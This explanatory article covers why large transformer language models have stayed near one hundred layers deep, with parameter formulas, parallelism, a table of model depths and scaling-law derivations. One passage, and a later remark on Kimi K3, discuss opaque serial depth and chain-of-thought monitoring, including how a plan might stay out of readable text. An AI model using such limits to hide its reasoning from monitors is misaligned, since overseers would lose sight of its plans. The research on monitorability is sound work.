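# Why the largest transformer language models have stayed near one hundred layers deep

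## What a layer is and why layers run one after another

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every word or word fragment in the text, changes those numbers, and passes them to the next layer. The number of layers is the model's depth. Developers choose it before training, and every word then goes through all of the layers.

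GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93, even though the computing power used for training grew enormously between the two. The number of layers limits how many steps of computation a model can run one after another before it produces its next piece of text.

### One token's path through the stack

The transformer began as a translation system. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described one stack of six layers that processed the source sentence and a second stack of six that produced the translation. Models such as GPT-3 keep only one stack, which predicts what comes next in the text.

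Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words and word fragments. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up the last token, "cabinet", in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. GPT-2 adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text, and the sum enters the first layer.

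Each layer adds its output to this vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any point in the stack, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "cabinet" with the keys of all five tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The vector at "cabinet" can thus pick up from the word "keys" that the subject of the sentence is plural. A fourth matrix converts the result into a form the layer can add to the residual stream. Each layer runs many such comparisons at once, in units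 called heads, and a mask stops any token from drawing on tokens that come after it.

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that lengthens it, usually to four times its original length, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (the 2017 version sets negative numbers to zero). A second matrix then restores the original length, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream as well. The next layer repeats the same two parts with its own weights. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "cabinet" into a probability for each vocabulary entry, and the model picks one, most likely "are".

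Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, wrote out GPT-2 as pseudocode. Its core, slightly abbreviated, is a short loop:

```
for l = 1, 2, ..., L:
    X = X + Attention_l( norm(X) )
    X = X + FeedForward_l( norm(X) )
```

X holds the residual streams of all tokens so far, and norm rescales each vector to a standard size. The loop runs L times regardless of how simple or difficult the text is.

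Depth, written L, is the number of iterations of this loop. Width, written d, is the number of values in the vector that carries a token's state between layers. The aspect ratio is d/L. A forward pass runs all L layers once and produces one next token. In published layer counts, including GPT-3's 96, an attention part and its feed-forward part together make up one layer, though some theoretical papers count them separately, which doubles the number.

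### Where the parameters are

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and almost all of them sit in the matrices just described. Attention has four matrices of size d × d, for queries, keys, values and output, which makes 4d² weights. The feed-forward part has one matrix of size d × 4d and one of size 4d × d, which makes 8d². A layer therefore holds about 12d² weights, and a model with L layers holds

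N ≈ 12·L·d².

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula and leaves the embedding table out of the count. The formula works well on real models. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) gives the shape of the largest GPT-2, usually called GPT-2 XL, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the shape of GPT-3.

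| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth L | 48 | 96 | 2× |
| Width d | 1,600 | 12,288 | 7.7× |
| Aspect ratio d/L | 33 | 128 | 3.8× |
| 12·L·d² | 1.47 billion | 173.9 billion | 118× |
| Published parameters | 1.54 billion | 175.0 billion | 113× |

The formula underestimates the number of weights in GPT-2 XL by about 4%, mostly because it leaves out the embedding table, which holds 80 million weights. For GPT-3 the shortfall is under 1%, because the table grows only in proportion to width while the layers grow with the square of width.

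Doubling a model's depth doubles its parameters, but doubling its width quadruples them, so a model can become more than a hundred times larger while its depth only doubles. If OpenAI had kept GPT-2 XL's ratio of width to depth, a model with GPT-3's parameter count would have had about 235 layers. If it had kept the width at 1,600 and put all the growth into depth, the model would have had roughly 5,700.

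The number of parameters also determines the amount of arithmetic. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, plus a smaller term for attention over long texts. For a given N, the model's shape hardly changes this total. Kaplan and colleagues trained one model with 6 layers of width 4,288 and another with 207 layers of width 768. By the formula, they have 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, so they need similar amounts of arithmetic, but a token in the second model goes through more than thirty times as many layers.

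GPT-3 is a dense model, which means that every token uses all of the model's weights. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small selector sends each token to only a few of them. For example, a layer with 64 experts of ordinary size that uses two per token stores 516d² weights, 43 times as many as a dense layer, but each token uses only 20d² of them. A model's total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are the weights that process a given token. Because the chosen experts run side by side, a developer can multiply a model's total parameters this way without adding layers.

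### Work that chips can share, and work that has to wait

Matrix multiplication is easy to divide among chips that work at the same time, because each number in the output depends on the input vector and one column of weights, and not on the other outputs. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works inside a layer. Each chip multiplies the input by one block of columns from the first feed-forward matrix, applies the nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies those by the matching rows of the second matrix. The chips need to exchange data only after this, to add up their partial results. Attention is even easier to divide, since heads work independently and each chip can take a few. The whole layer needs two rounds of adding up in a forward pass. This method, called tensor parallelism,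 lets a wider layer use more chips.

Layers can't be similarly divided to run at the same time. Layer k+1 takes the residual stream as its input, and that input is incomplete until layer k has added its output. If layers were purely linear, engineers could multiply their matrices together in advance and replace the whole stack with a single layer. The nonlinear functions prevent this. For example, a chip can't compute which numbers in layer 40 are negative and must be set to zero until it has the output of layer 39.

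Engineers place different layers on different chips, a method called pipeline parallelism, to fit models too large for one chip and to work on several requests at once. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, needs about 405 gigabytes for its weights alone at one byte per weight, more than a single chip can hold. Each chip holds a group of consecutive layers, so the first chip can start on a second request while the next chip continues with the first. Each token still passes through the groups in order. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) compared pipeline parallelism with tensor parallelism on Llama 3.1 models, mostly in simulation. It found that tensor parallelism shortened the wait for an answer, while pipeline parallelism was better suited to raising the number of tokens produced per second across all requests.

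The architecture sets this rule, but a trained model may depend on it less than the loop suggests. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B, a smaller Meta model, by running some pairs of neighbouring layers side by side, so that the second layer of each pair no longer received the first one's output. This cut the effective depth by 21% and made generation up to 1.29 times faster, with a modest loss of accuracy. L is therefore an upper limit on the number of dependent steps in a pass, and only experiments can show how many of them a model really uses.

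### Why a longer prompt adds no steps but written text does

A longer prompt gives a model more material and more parallel work at each layer, but no more serial steps. When a layer processes "cabinet", it uses the vectors that the layer below produced for "The", "keys" and the rest. Information can stay at the same token or move to a later one, but either way it moves up a layer. In a model with L layers, every path from a prompt token to the prediction therefore passes through at most L layers, even if the prompt is a whole book.

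The original transformer was designed to shorten the chain of steps that must run one after another. Earlier recurrent networks read text one position at a time, with each state depending on the one before, so the chain grew with the length of the text and training was slow. Vaswani and colleagues replaced recurrence with attention, which connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations per layer. The shorter chain made training on huge amounts of text practical.

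When a model generates text, it has to process tokens one after another again. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) distinguishes processing the prompt, which takes one forward pass with all tokens in parallel, from generating the output, which takes one full pass per token because the model cannot embed a token before choosing it. Once the model has chosen "are", that token enters at the bottom of the stack, so layer 1 can use the result of the top layer's computation. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can thus run up to 96,000 layers in sequence. However, each token passes little information back to layer 1. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries at most about 16 bits, while a GPT-2 XL state vector contains 1,600 numbers. Attention also passes internal vectors from earlier tokens to later ones, but each layer's vectors are only available to the next layer up,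 so this adds no depth.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that if a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision answers immediately, it can solve only problems that can be solved by logic circuits whose number of levels stays constant as the input grows. If the same kind of transformer first writes T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can.

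They also trained small transformers on four tasks. The first, adding numbers modulo a fixed number, is easy to do in parallel, and one layer was enough for the simplest version, adding modulo 2. The other three were composing chains of permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating logic circuits. In repeated squaring, each square depends on the previous one, and nobody knows a general shortcut. On these three tasks, models that wrote out their steps succeeded once depth passed a small threshold, while models that didn't needed great depth or failed altogether.

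A newer paper, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), proves that allowing more written steps keeps extending what transformers can solve. For any reasonable budget of steps at least as large as the input length, a slightly faster-growing budget lets them solve problems that the smaller budget does not. Both proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish exactly what 96 layers can do with a prompt of ordinary length.

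The layer count therefore matters for safety, because it affects whether people can see what a model is planning. People can read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, far more easily than they can interpret the vectors inside a forward pass. If a plan needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, the model must put some intermediate results into the text, where a person or a monitoring program may notice them. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this limit measurable by defining opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that does not pass through readable text. A single pass can still do an enormous amount of work in parallel, so a plan with few dependent steps may never need to appear in writing.

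### Three premises about the layer count

Three explanations could account for a depth that has stayed near one hundred, and more than one of them may be true.

1. **Loss depends little on shape.** Loss is the model's error in predicting the next token. If two models with equal parameter counts reach nearly the same loss whether they are deep or wide, developers have little reason to add layers. On its own, however, this premise would permit 300 layers as readily as 100, so it needs help from something that makes layers expensive.

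2. **Every layer costs time that more chips cannot remove.** Cutler, Kandoor and colleagues (2025), in *StagFormer*, state that the time to produce a token grows linearly with depth, and that a standard transformer has no way around it. Their own remedy changes the architecture: the upper half of the stack works from the lower half's results for earlier tokens, without waiting for the current one. If this premise holds, a deep model is slower to use than a wide one that does the same amount of arithmetic.

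3. **Deep stacks are hard to train.** Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, and the additions pile up. GPT-2 already needed an adjustment at 48 layers: Radford and colleagues shrank certain starting weights by a factor that depends on the number of layers. If this premise holds, extra layers beyond some point learn poorly or contribute little, and better training methods should push that point upwards.

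## Layer counts from GPT-2 to the models of 2026

The three premises are worth testing only if depth has stayed roughly constant. Since 2020 it mostly has, though "near one hundred" is a loose description. Large models with published layer counts range from 36 to 126 layers.

The table lists well-known large models in order of release. Most figures come from the developer's paper, model card or configuration file. Five of the newest rows rely on Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. A dash marks a figure missing from the source.

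| Model (developer) | Year | Layers L | Width d | Total parameters | Active parameters | d/L | Official? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (OpenAI) | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 33 | yes |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 128 | yes |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 2021 | 80 | 16,384 | 280 billion | 280 billion | 205 | yes |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft, NVIDIA) | 2021 | 105 | 20,480 | 530 billion | 530 billion | 195 | yes |
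| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 118 | 18,432 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 156 | yes |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 120 | – | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | – | no, leak |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 130 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 61 | 7,168 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 118 | yes |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 94 | 4,096 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 44 | yes |
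| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 61 | 7,168 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 118 | yes |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 2025 | 92 | 5,120 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 56 | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | 36 | 2,880 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 80 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 61 | 7,168 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 118 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 43 | 4,096 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 95 | yes |
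| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 77 | yes |
| Step-5 Preview (StepFun) | 2026 | 92 | – | 600 billion | 27 billion | – | via Raschka |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 2026 | 70 | – | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | – | via Raschka |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 2026 | 62 | 8,192 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 132 | via Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 77 | via Raschka |
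| Hy4 (Tencent) | 2026 | 78 | – | 770 billion | 49 billion | – | via Raschka |

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. The 120 layers and the parameter counts in the table come from a leaked description that SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, published in July 2023. The layer count is close to those of PaLM, which came out a year earlier with 118 layers, and Llama 3.1 405B, which came out a year later with 126, but nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it.

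Kimi K3's layer count is more certain because anyone can check it against the released weights. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the weight files hold one small query vector for each layer's attention part, one for each feed-forward part, and one for the final output. The total is 187 vectors, which corresponds to 93 layers. K3.1 Pro is the same network with further training. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that Moonshot replaced the attention in 24 of the 93 layers with a more efficient kind and kept the number of layers the same.

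### How near to one hundred

These figures exclude GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards, and GPT-4, whose layer count comes from a leak. Of the other eighteen models, seven have between 90 and 110 layers, two have more, and nine have fewer. The average across the eighteen is 81 layers.

Depth and width depend more on the type of model than on its release year. The five dense models from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B have 80 to 126 layers and widths of at least 12,288. The mixture-of-experts models, which took over from late 2024, have 36 to 94 layers, and none with a known width exceeds 8,192. Width has therefore fallen since GPT-3. Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it has three fewer layers, and each is little more than half as wide.

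The typical layer count is even further below one hundred in the newest releases. Raschka's gallery contains eleven models from October and November 2026 with more than 400 billion total parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the only one with more than 78 distinct layers. Mistral's trillion-parameter model has 72, Meta's Muse Spark Open has 62, and three others have 48 to 52.

The near-match between GPT-3's 96 layers and Kimi K3's 93 is partly a coincidence. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the leading open models of 2024 and 2025, both had 61 layers. Someone comparing GPT-3 with Kimi K2 in 2025 would have concluded that depth was falling.

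In six years, no flagship model with a published count has had more than 126 distinct layers. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020, with their 207-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model, that deeper transformers can be built. The three premises therefore have to explain why developers of large models chose not to go deeper.

### What developers count as a layer

Some newer designs don't fit the usual definition of a layer, so their layer counts are less comparable than they look. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, released a model in November 2026 with 38 blocks, each containing two attention parts. Its depth is 38 or 76, depending on whether one counts blocks or attention parts. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 8 attention parts, 40 parts of a recurrent substitute for attention called Mamba-2, and 40 expert parts. These 88 units amount to only about 44 layers in the usual sense. Z.ai's GLM-5.4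 has 78 layers but runs 28 of them twice, so each token goes through 106.

Width has also become ambiguous. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that carries four state vectors per token between layers instead of one. Each attention or feed-forward part takes a weighted mixture of the four as input, and the model then mixes the output back into all four. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore carries 28,672 numbers per token between layers, while each part still takes in 7,168. The table gives the smaller number because it determines the size of the matrices.

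### Serial depth and active parameters

Measuring depth without counting layers avoids some of this difficulty. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes such a measure, building on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' opaque serial depth. The paper translates a model into a circuit of steps that each take two 32-bit numbers and produce one, then counts the steps along the longest path.

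Most of those steps come from adding up long lists of numbers, as every matrix multiplication does. A circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair sums, and so on, so 4,096 numbers need only 12 rounds. For a standard transformer that reads a text of S tokens, the serial depth comes to roughly

L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up to whole numbers. GPT-2 XL, which reads up to 1,024 tokens, gets 71 steps per layer and about 3,400 in total. Llama 3.1 405B gets 90 per layer and about 11,300 in total. It is ten times wider than GPT-2 XL and reads texts 128 times as long, yet each of its layers is only about a quarter deeper. The number of layers accounts for most of the difference, and Sheffield and colleagues find a strong correlation between the two measures across open models.

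They then plotted serial depth against active parameters for open-weight models. Depth grew roughly as

serial depth ∝ N^0.26,

where N is the number of active parameters. At that rate, a model has to use about 14 times as many parameters per token before its depth doubles.

If a dense model keeps its proportions as it grows, d is a fixed multiple of L, and N ≈ 12·L·d² grows with the cube of depth. Depth then grows as N^0.33, doubling with every eightfold increase in parameters. The exponent of 0.26 is somewhat lower, which suggests that bigger models also tend to be wider for their depth. The difference is not large, and the cube rule applies only loosely to mixtures of experts, where N also depends on the number and size of the experts.

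The fit describes a tendency, and individual models can be far from it because the number of active parameters does not dictate depth. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 both use 32 billion parameters per token, but Kimi K2 has 61 layers and GLM-4.5 has 92. Step-5 Preview has 92 layers with 27 billion active parameters, while Kimi K3 has 93 layers with 104 billion.

Serial depth is also a flawed stand-in for layer count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores far above similar models because it repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers at two points in every layer. This adds about 100 steps at each point, or 12,200 over 61 layers, but involves very little arithmetic and no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They take Kimi K3's high score more seriously. In 69 of its layers, Kimi Delta Attention carries a running state from token to token, which lengthens the chain of dependent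 steps inside the layer. They think this makes K3 somewhat harder to monitor than an ordinary transformer of its size, but probably easier than if Moonshot had reached the same serial depth by adding layers.

The fit covers only models with public weights. It describes the depths developers chose and doesn't show which depth would have worked best.

### Where the growth went instead

The number of active parameters has not grown overall since GPT-3, at least in open models. GPT-3 uses 175 billion for every token, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 stores about 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 72 billion per token, according to *CypherTurn* (2026). Of the models in the table with official figures, only four use more per token than GPT-3. All four are dense, and the newest is from 2024.

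With a fixed number of active parameters, a developer can add layers only by making each one smaller. One layer of GPT-3 holds about 1.8 billion weights, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would be enough for only 27 such layers. DeepSeek fits 61 layers into the model by making them narrower.

Much of the extra computing power went into training on more text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter the model uses, with two for the forward pass and about four to work out how to change the weights. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took roughly 10²⁵. V4-Pro therefore required 31 times as much computation as GPT-3, even though it uses less than a third as many parameters per token. The 110-fold increase in text more than accounts for the difference. Llama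 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much computation as GPT-3, with 52 times as much text and 2.3 times as many parameters.

These increases are small next to the growth at the frontier. Sheffield and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training compute for frontier models has risen about fivefold a year, which would compound to more than ten-thousandfold over six years. V4-Pro's increase over GPT-3 is far smaller. The open models show what developers do with tens of times GPT-3's compute, but it is less certain that they make the same choices at the largest budgets.

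Another large share of the growth went into experts. Kimi K3 has one dense layer and 92 layers with experts. Each of the 92 has 896 selectable experts, 16 of which process any given token, and two more that process every token. An expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, or about 33 million weights in total. The selectable experts in all 92 layers contain 2.7 trillion weights, about 97% of the model. The remaining few per cent includes the attention in all 93 layers.

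Some developers add parameters outside the layers. Meituan's model keeps about 135 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. The model fetches entries from these tables instead of computing them, so the tables add parameters without making a forward pass longer.

Developers used the last big share of computation to let models write more before they answer. DeepSeek (2026) offers V4 in three modes, from quick replies to extended reasoning "at maximum capacity", and Kimi K3 always reasons in text first. Doubling a model's depth would add as many serial steps as one extra written token does, but those steps would run for every token, including the easy ones, while written reasoning adds computation only when someone asks for it.

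DeepSeek's comparison of its two V4 models shows that generating more reasoning text can partly substitute for a bigger model. V4-Flash has 43 layers and 13 billion active parameters, while V4-Pro has 61 layers and 49 billion. In its longest reasoning mode, V4-Flash gets results close to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks if it is allowed to generate more text while reasoning. It still does worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks that involve using tools over many steps. The two models differ in size as well as depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of V4-Pro's 18 additional layers.

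DeepSeek also devoted much of its redesign to reducing the computation and memory that long texts require. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for storing earlier tokens' keys and values. These reductions make long written reasoning more practical without changing the number of layers.

### Two successors to the same 61 layers

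DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both mixtures of experts with 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Their developers each built a much larger successor in 2026, but made opposite decisions about depth.

DeepSeek kept the backbone. V4-Pro has the same 61 layers and the same width as V3, yet its total parameters went from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion. Three changes explain nearly all of that:

- The number of selectable experts per layer rose from 256 to 384, a factor of 1.5.
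- Each expert's inner width rose from 2,048 to 3,072, another factor of 1.5.
- The first three layers, which had been dense in V3, got experts too, a factor of 1.05.

Together these changes multiply the expert weights by about 2.4, which matches the growth of the whole model. To reach the same size by adding V3-style layers instead, DeepSeek would have needed about 145 layers in total. The number of parameters used per token rose only from 37 to 49 billion, because V4-Pro uses six of its larger experts for each token, while V3 used eight smaller ones. V4-Pro was also trained on more than twice as much text, so its training took about three times as much compute as V3's, but it has no more layers than V3.

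Moonshot AI, by contrast, increased depth. It kept Kimi K2's shape through several updates, and its *Kimi K2.6* model card, from 2026, still lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Kimi K3 then rose to 93 layers at the same width, an increase of just over half. The number of experts per layer also rose, from 384 to 896, but each expert shrank by a quarter, so a layer holds about 1.75 times as many expert weights as before. With 92 expert layers instead of 60, total expert weights grew about 2.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, depth accounts for a little under half of that growth. Active parameters more than tripled, from 32 to 104 billion.

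| | DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | Kimi K2 to K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 → 61 | 61 → 93 |
| Width | 7,168 → 7,168 | 7,168 → 7,168 |
| Total parameters | 2.4× | 2.8× |
| Active parameters | 1.3× | 3.3× |
| Depth change expected from the 0.26 fit | 1.08× | 1.36× |
| Actual change in layers | 1.00× | 1.52× |

Both changes roughly follow the fit. DeepSeek barely raised the number of active parameters and added no layers, while Moonshot tripled the number and added many layers. Part of the difference between the two companies may therefore be due to how much compute each was willing to use per token. Moonshot still went deeper than the fit predicts, possibly because it had changed how layers use the outputs of earlier ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek also changed the connections between its layers and stayed at 61.

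The comparison also doesn't show which choice was better. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. It credits this jointly to the new attention, the new connections between layers, the larger number of experts and better training data. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of the gain came from the 32 extra layers.

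DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, has 18 fewer layers than V3.2, which is the same size as V3, and uses about a third as many parameters per token. Before any fine-tuning, V4-Flash still scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of the 24 benchmarks that DeepSeek ran, with the largest gains in knowledge and long texts. V3.2 did clearly better on some harder problems, scoring 60.5 against 57.4 on the mathematics test MATH and 63.9 against 56.8 on the programming test BigCodeBench. Its extra layers could explain this lead if depth helps most with multi-step problems, but so could the larger number of parameters it uses per token.

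MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also added parameters without adding layers, as DeepSeek had. Its M2.7 has 62 layers, 230 billion total parameters and about 10 billion active ones. A much bigger model it released in October 2026 has 60 layers, 428 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 40 layers, down from 43 in V4-Flash, and almost twice as many total parameters, not counting its lookup memory. Of these developers, only Moonshot added layers.

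### Closed models after GPT-4

OpenAI published the full shape of GPT-3 but has not done so for its closed flagships from GPT-4 onward, so outsiders have had to infer their sizes. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated sizes for Epoch AI from prices and speeds. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and served 100 to 150 tokens per second. The original GPT-4 cost $60, and the later GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at 55 tokens per second at most. Using these figures and a model of the cost of running GPT-4 on rented chips, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could be off by a factor of two. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet he guessed about 400 billion.

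Erdil gave four reasons for the shrinkage. Demand surged after ChatGPT, so the cost of running a model began to matter more than the cost of training it, and developers trained smaller models on more text or trained them to imitate larger ones. New research on scaling, known as the Chinchilla laws, had shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Models that write long reasoning before they answer need to produce tokens quickly and cheaply. Developers could also use compute to generate better training text, which improves a model without enlarging it.

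All four are reasons to spend less on each token, and they apply to depth as much as to parameter count. Models with fewer layers also respond faster, so some of the speed that Erdil attributed to a smaller parameter count may have come from having fewer layers, and the two effects can't be distinguished from prices and speeds alone.

He didn't expect the shrinking to last, and gave about 80% odds that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Open models, at least, have since passed GPT-4 in total size. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, Kimi K3 stores over one and a half times as many parameters but uses well under half as many per token, so it needs less compute for each token.

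Much less is publicly known about the depth of the strongest closed models of 2026. Moonshot itself ranks Kimi K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither company has published a layer count for them. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the serial depth of the deepest open one, but they say they don't know. OpenAI has said only that its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, which would allow for a 200-layer model if GPT-4 really had 120 layers.

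## Why a deeper or wider shape barely changes the loss

Kaplan and colleagues gave the first systematic evidence in 2020 that loss depends little on a model's shape. They varied the depth and adjusted the width to keep the number of weights in the layers fixed. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape of GPT-2 XL. The aspect ratios of these two models, width divided by depth, are 715 and 33.

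The result depends on how one counts parameters. When Kaplan and colleagues included the embedding table, depth seemed to matter a lot, because the table takes up a large share of a small, shallow model without making it much better. When they left the table out, models of different depths fell on a single curve, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme shapes.

A gap of 3% matters more than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly as models grow. In the same experiments, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by only about 5%. The 6-layer model did remarkably well for such an odd shape, but by that measure it only matched a better-shaped model with about a third fewer parameters.

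### A formula for the best shape

Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss changes little with shape, but they gave no formula for the best one. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derived one by splitting the loss into four parts:

loss = E + c_t/T^(1/3) + c_m/d + c_ℓ/L

E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other three terms make up the reducible loss. The first shrinks as the number of training tokens, T, grows. The second shrinks as the width, d, grows, because a vector with more numbers can hold more concepts before they interfere with one another. The third shrinks as the depth, L, grows, because the layers partly average out each other's errors. The constants c_t, c_m and c_ℓ come from fitting the formula to real training runs.

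Suppose a developer has a fixed number of parameters, N ≈ 12·L·d², and wants the shape with the lowest loss. Only the width and depth terms of the loss depend on shape, and we can derive the best balance between them in four steps.

1. With N fixed, depth follows from width: L = N/(12·d²).
2. The two terms then add up to c_m/d + 12·c_ℓ·d²/N. Widening the model shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, since it leaves fewer layers.
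3. The sum is smallest where the two effects cancel, which is where c_m/d² = 24·c_ℓ·d/N.
4. Putting 12·L·d² back in place of N and simplifying gives d/L = c_m/(2·c_ℓ).

The best aspect ratio is therefore the same for models of any size. Liu and Gore fitted the formula to 235 training runs from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments, which varied model size and the amount of text. They got c_m = 381 and c_ℓ = 2.98, so the best ratio is 381/(2 × 2.98), or about 64. A fit to Pythia, a family of smaller open models, gave about 37, but it used only six models.

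If the ratio of width to depth stays constant, depth grows only as the cube root of the number of parameters. At a ratio of 64, a dense model should have 100 layers at 49 billion parameters, 127 at 100 billion and 273 at a trillion. Depth grows even more slowly with compute. Liu and Gore find, in agreement with the Chinchilla experiments, that a developer should divide extra compute about equally between more parameters and more text. Parameters then grow as the square root of compute and depth as its sixth root, so doubling the depth takes 64 times as much compute.

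### What a wrong shape costs

At the best aspect ratio, the width term is twice the depth term. If the developer has also balanced the number of parameters against the amount of training text, the data term equals the other two combined. Half of the reducible loss then comes from limited data, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

This split is enough to calculate the effect of any other shape. If the developer doubles the depth and keeps N fixed, width must fall by a factor of √2. The depth term drops from 1 part to 0.5, while the width term rises from 2 parts to 2.83. The total rises 5.5%, from 6 parts to 6.33. If the developer halves the depth instead, the depth term rises to 2 parts and the width term falls to 1.41, so the total rises 6.9%.

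The last column of the table gives the extra training compute that would make up for the increase in loss. These values follow from the formula, which also implies that reducible loss falls only in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute.

| Depth compared with the best | Aspect ratio | Increase in reducible loss | Compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 512 | 33% | 5.6× |
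| ½ | 181 | 6.9% | 1.5× |
| ¾ | 99 | 1.1% | 1.07× |
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 1× |
| 1½ | 35 | 1.9% | 1.12× |
| 2 | 23 | 5.5% | 1.4× |
| 4 | 8 | 21% | 3.1× |

Liu and Gore's full fit gives a slightly wider band than these round numbers imply. Aspect ratios from about 20 to 180 add less than 5% to the reducible loss. They conclude that the shape doesn't need precise tuning. That is right for errors of a quarter or even a half in depth, but an error of a factor of two wastes roughly a third of the training budget, even though it hardly changes the loss.

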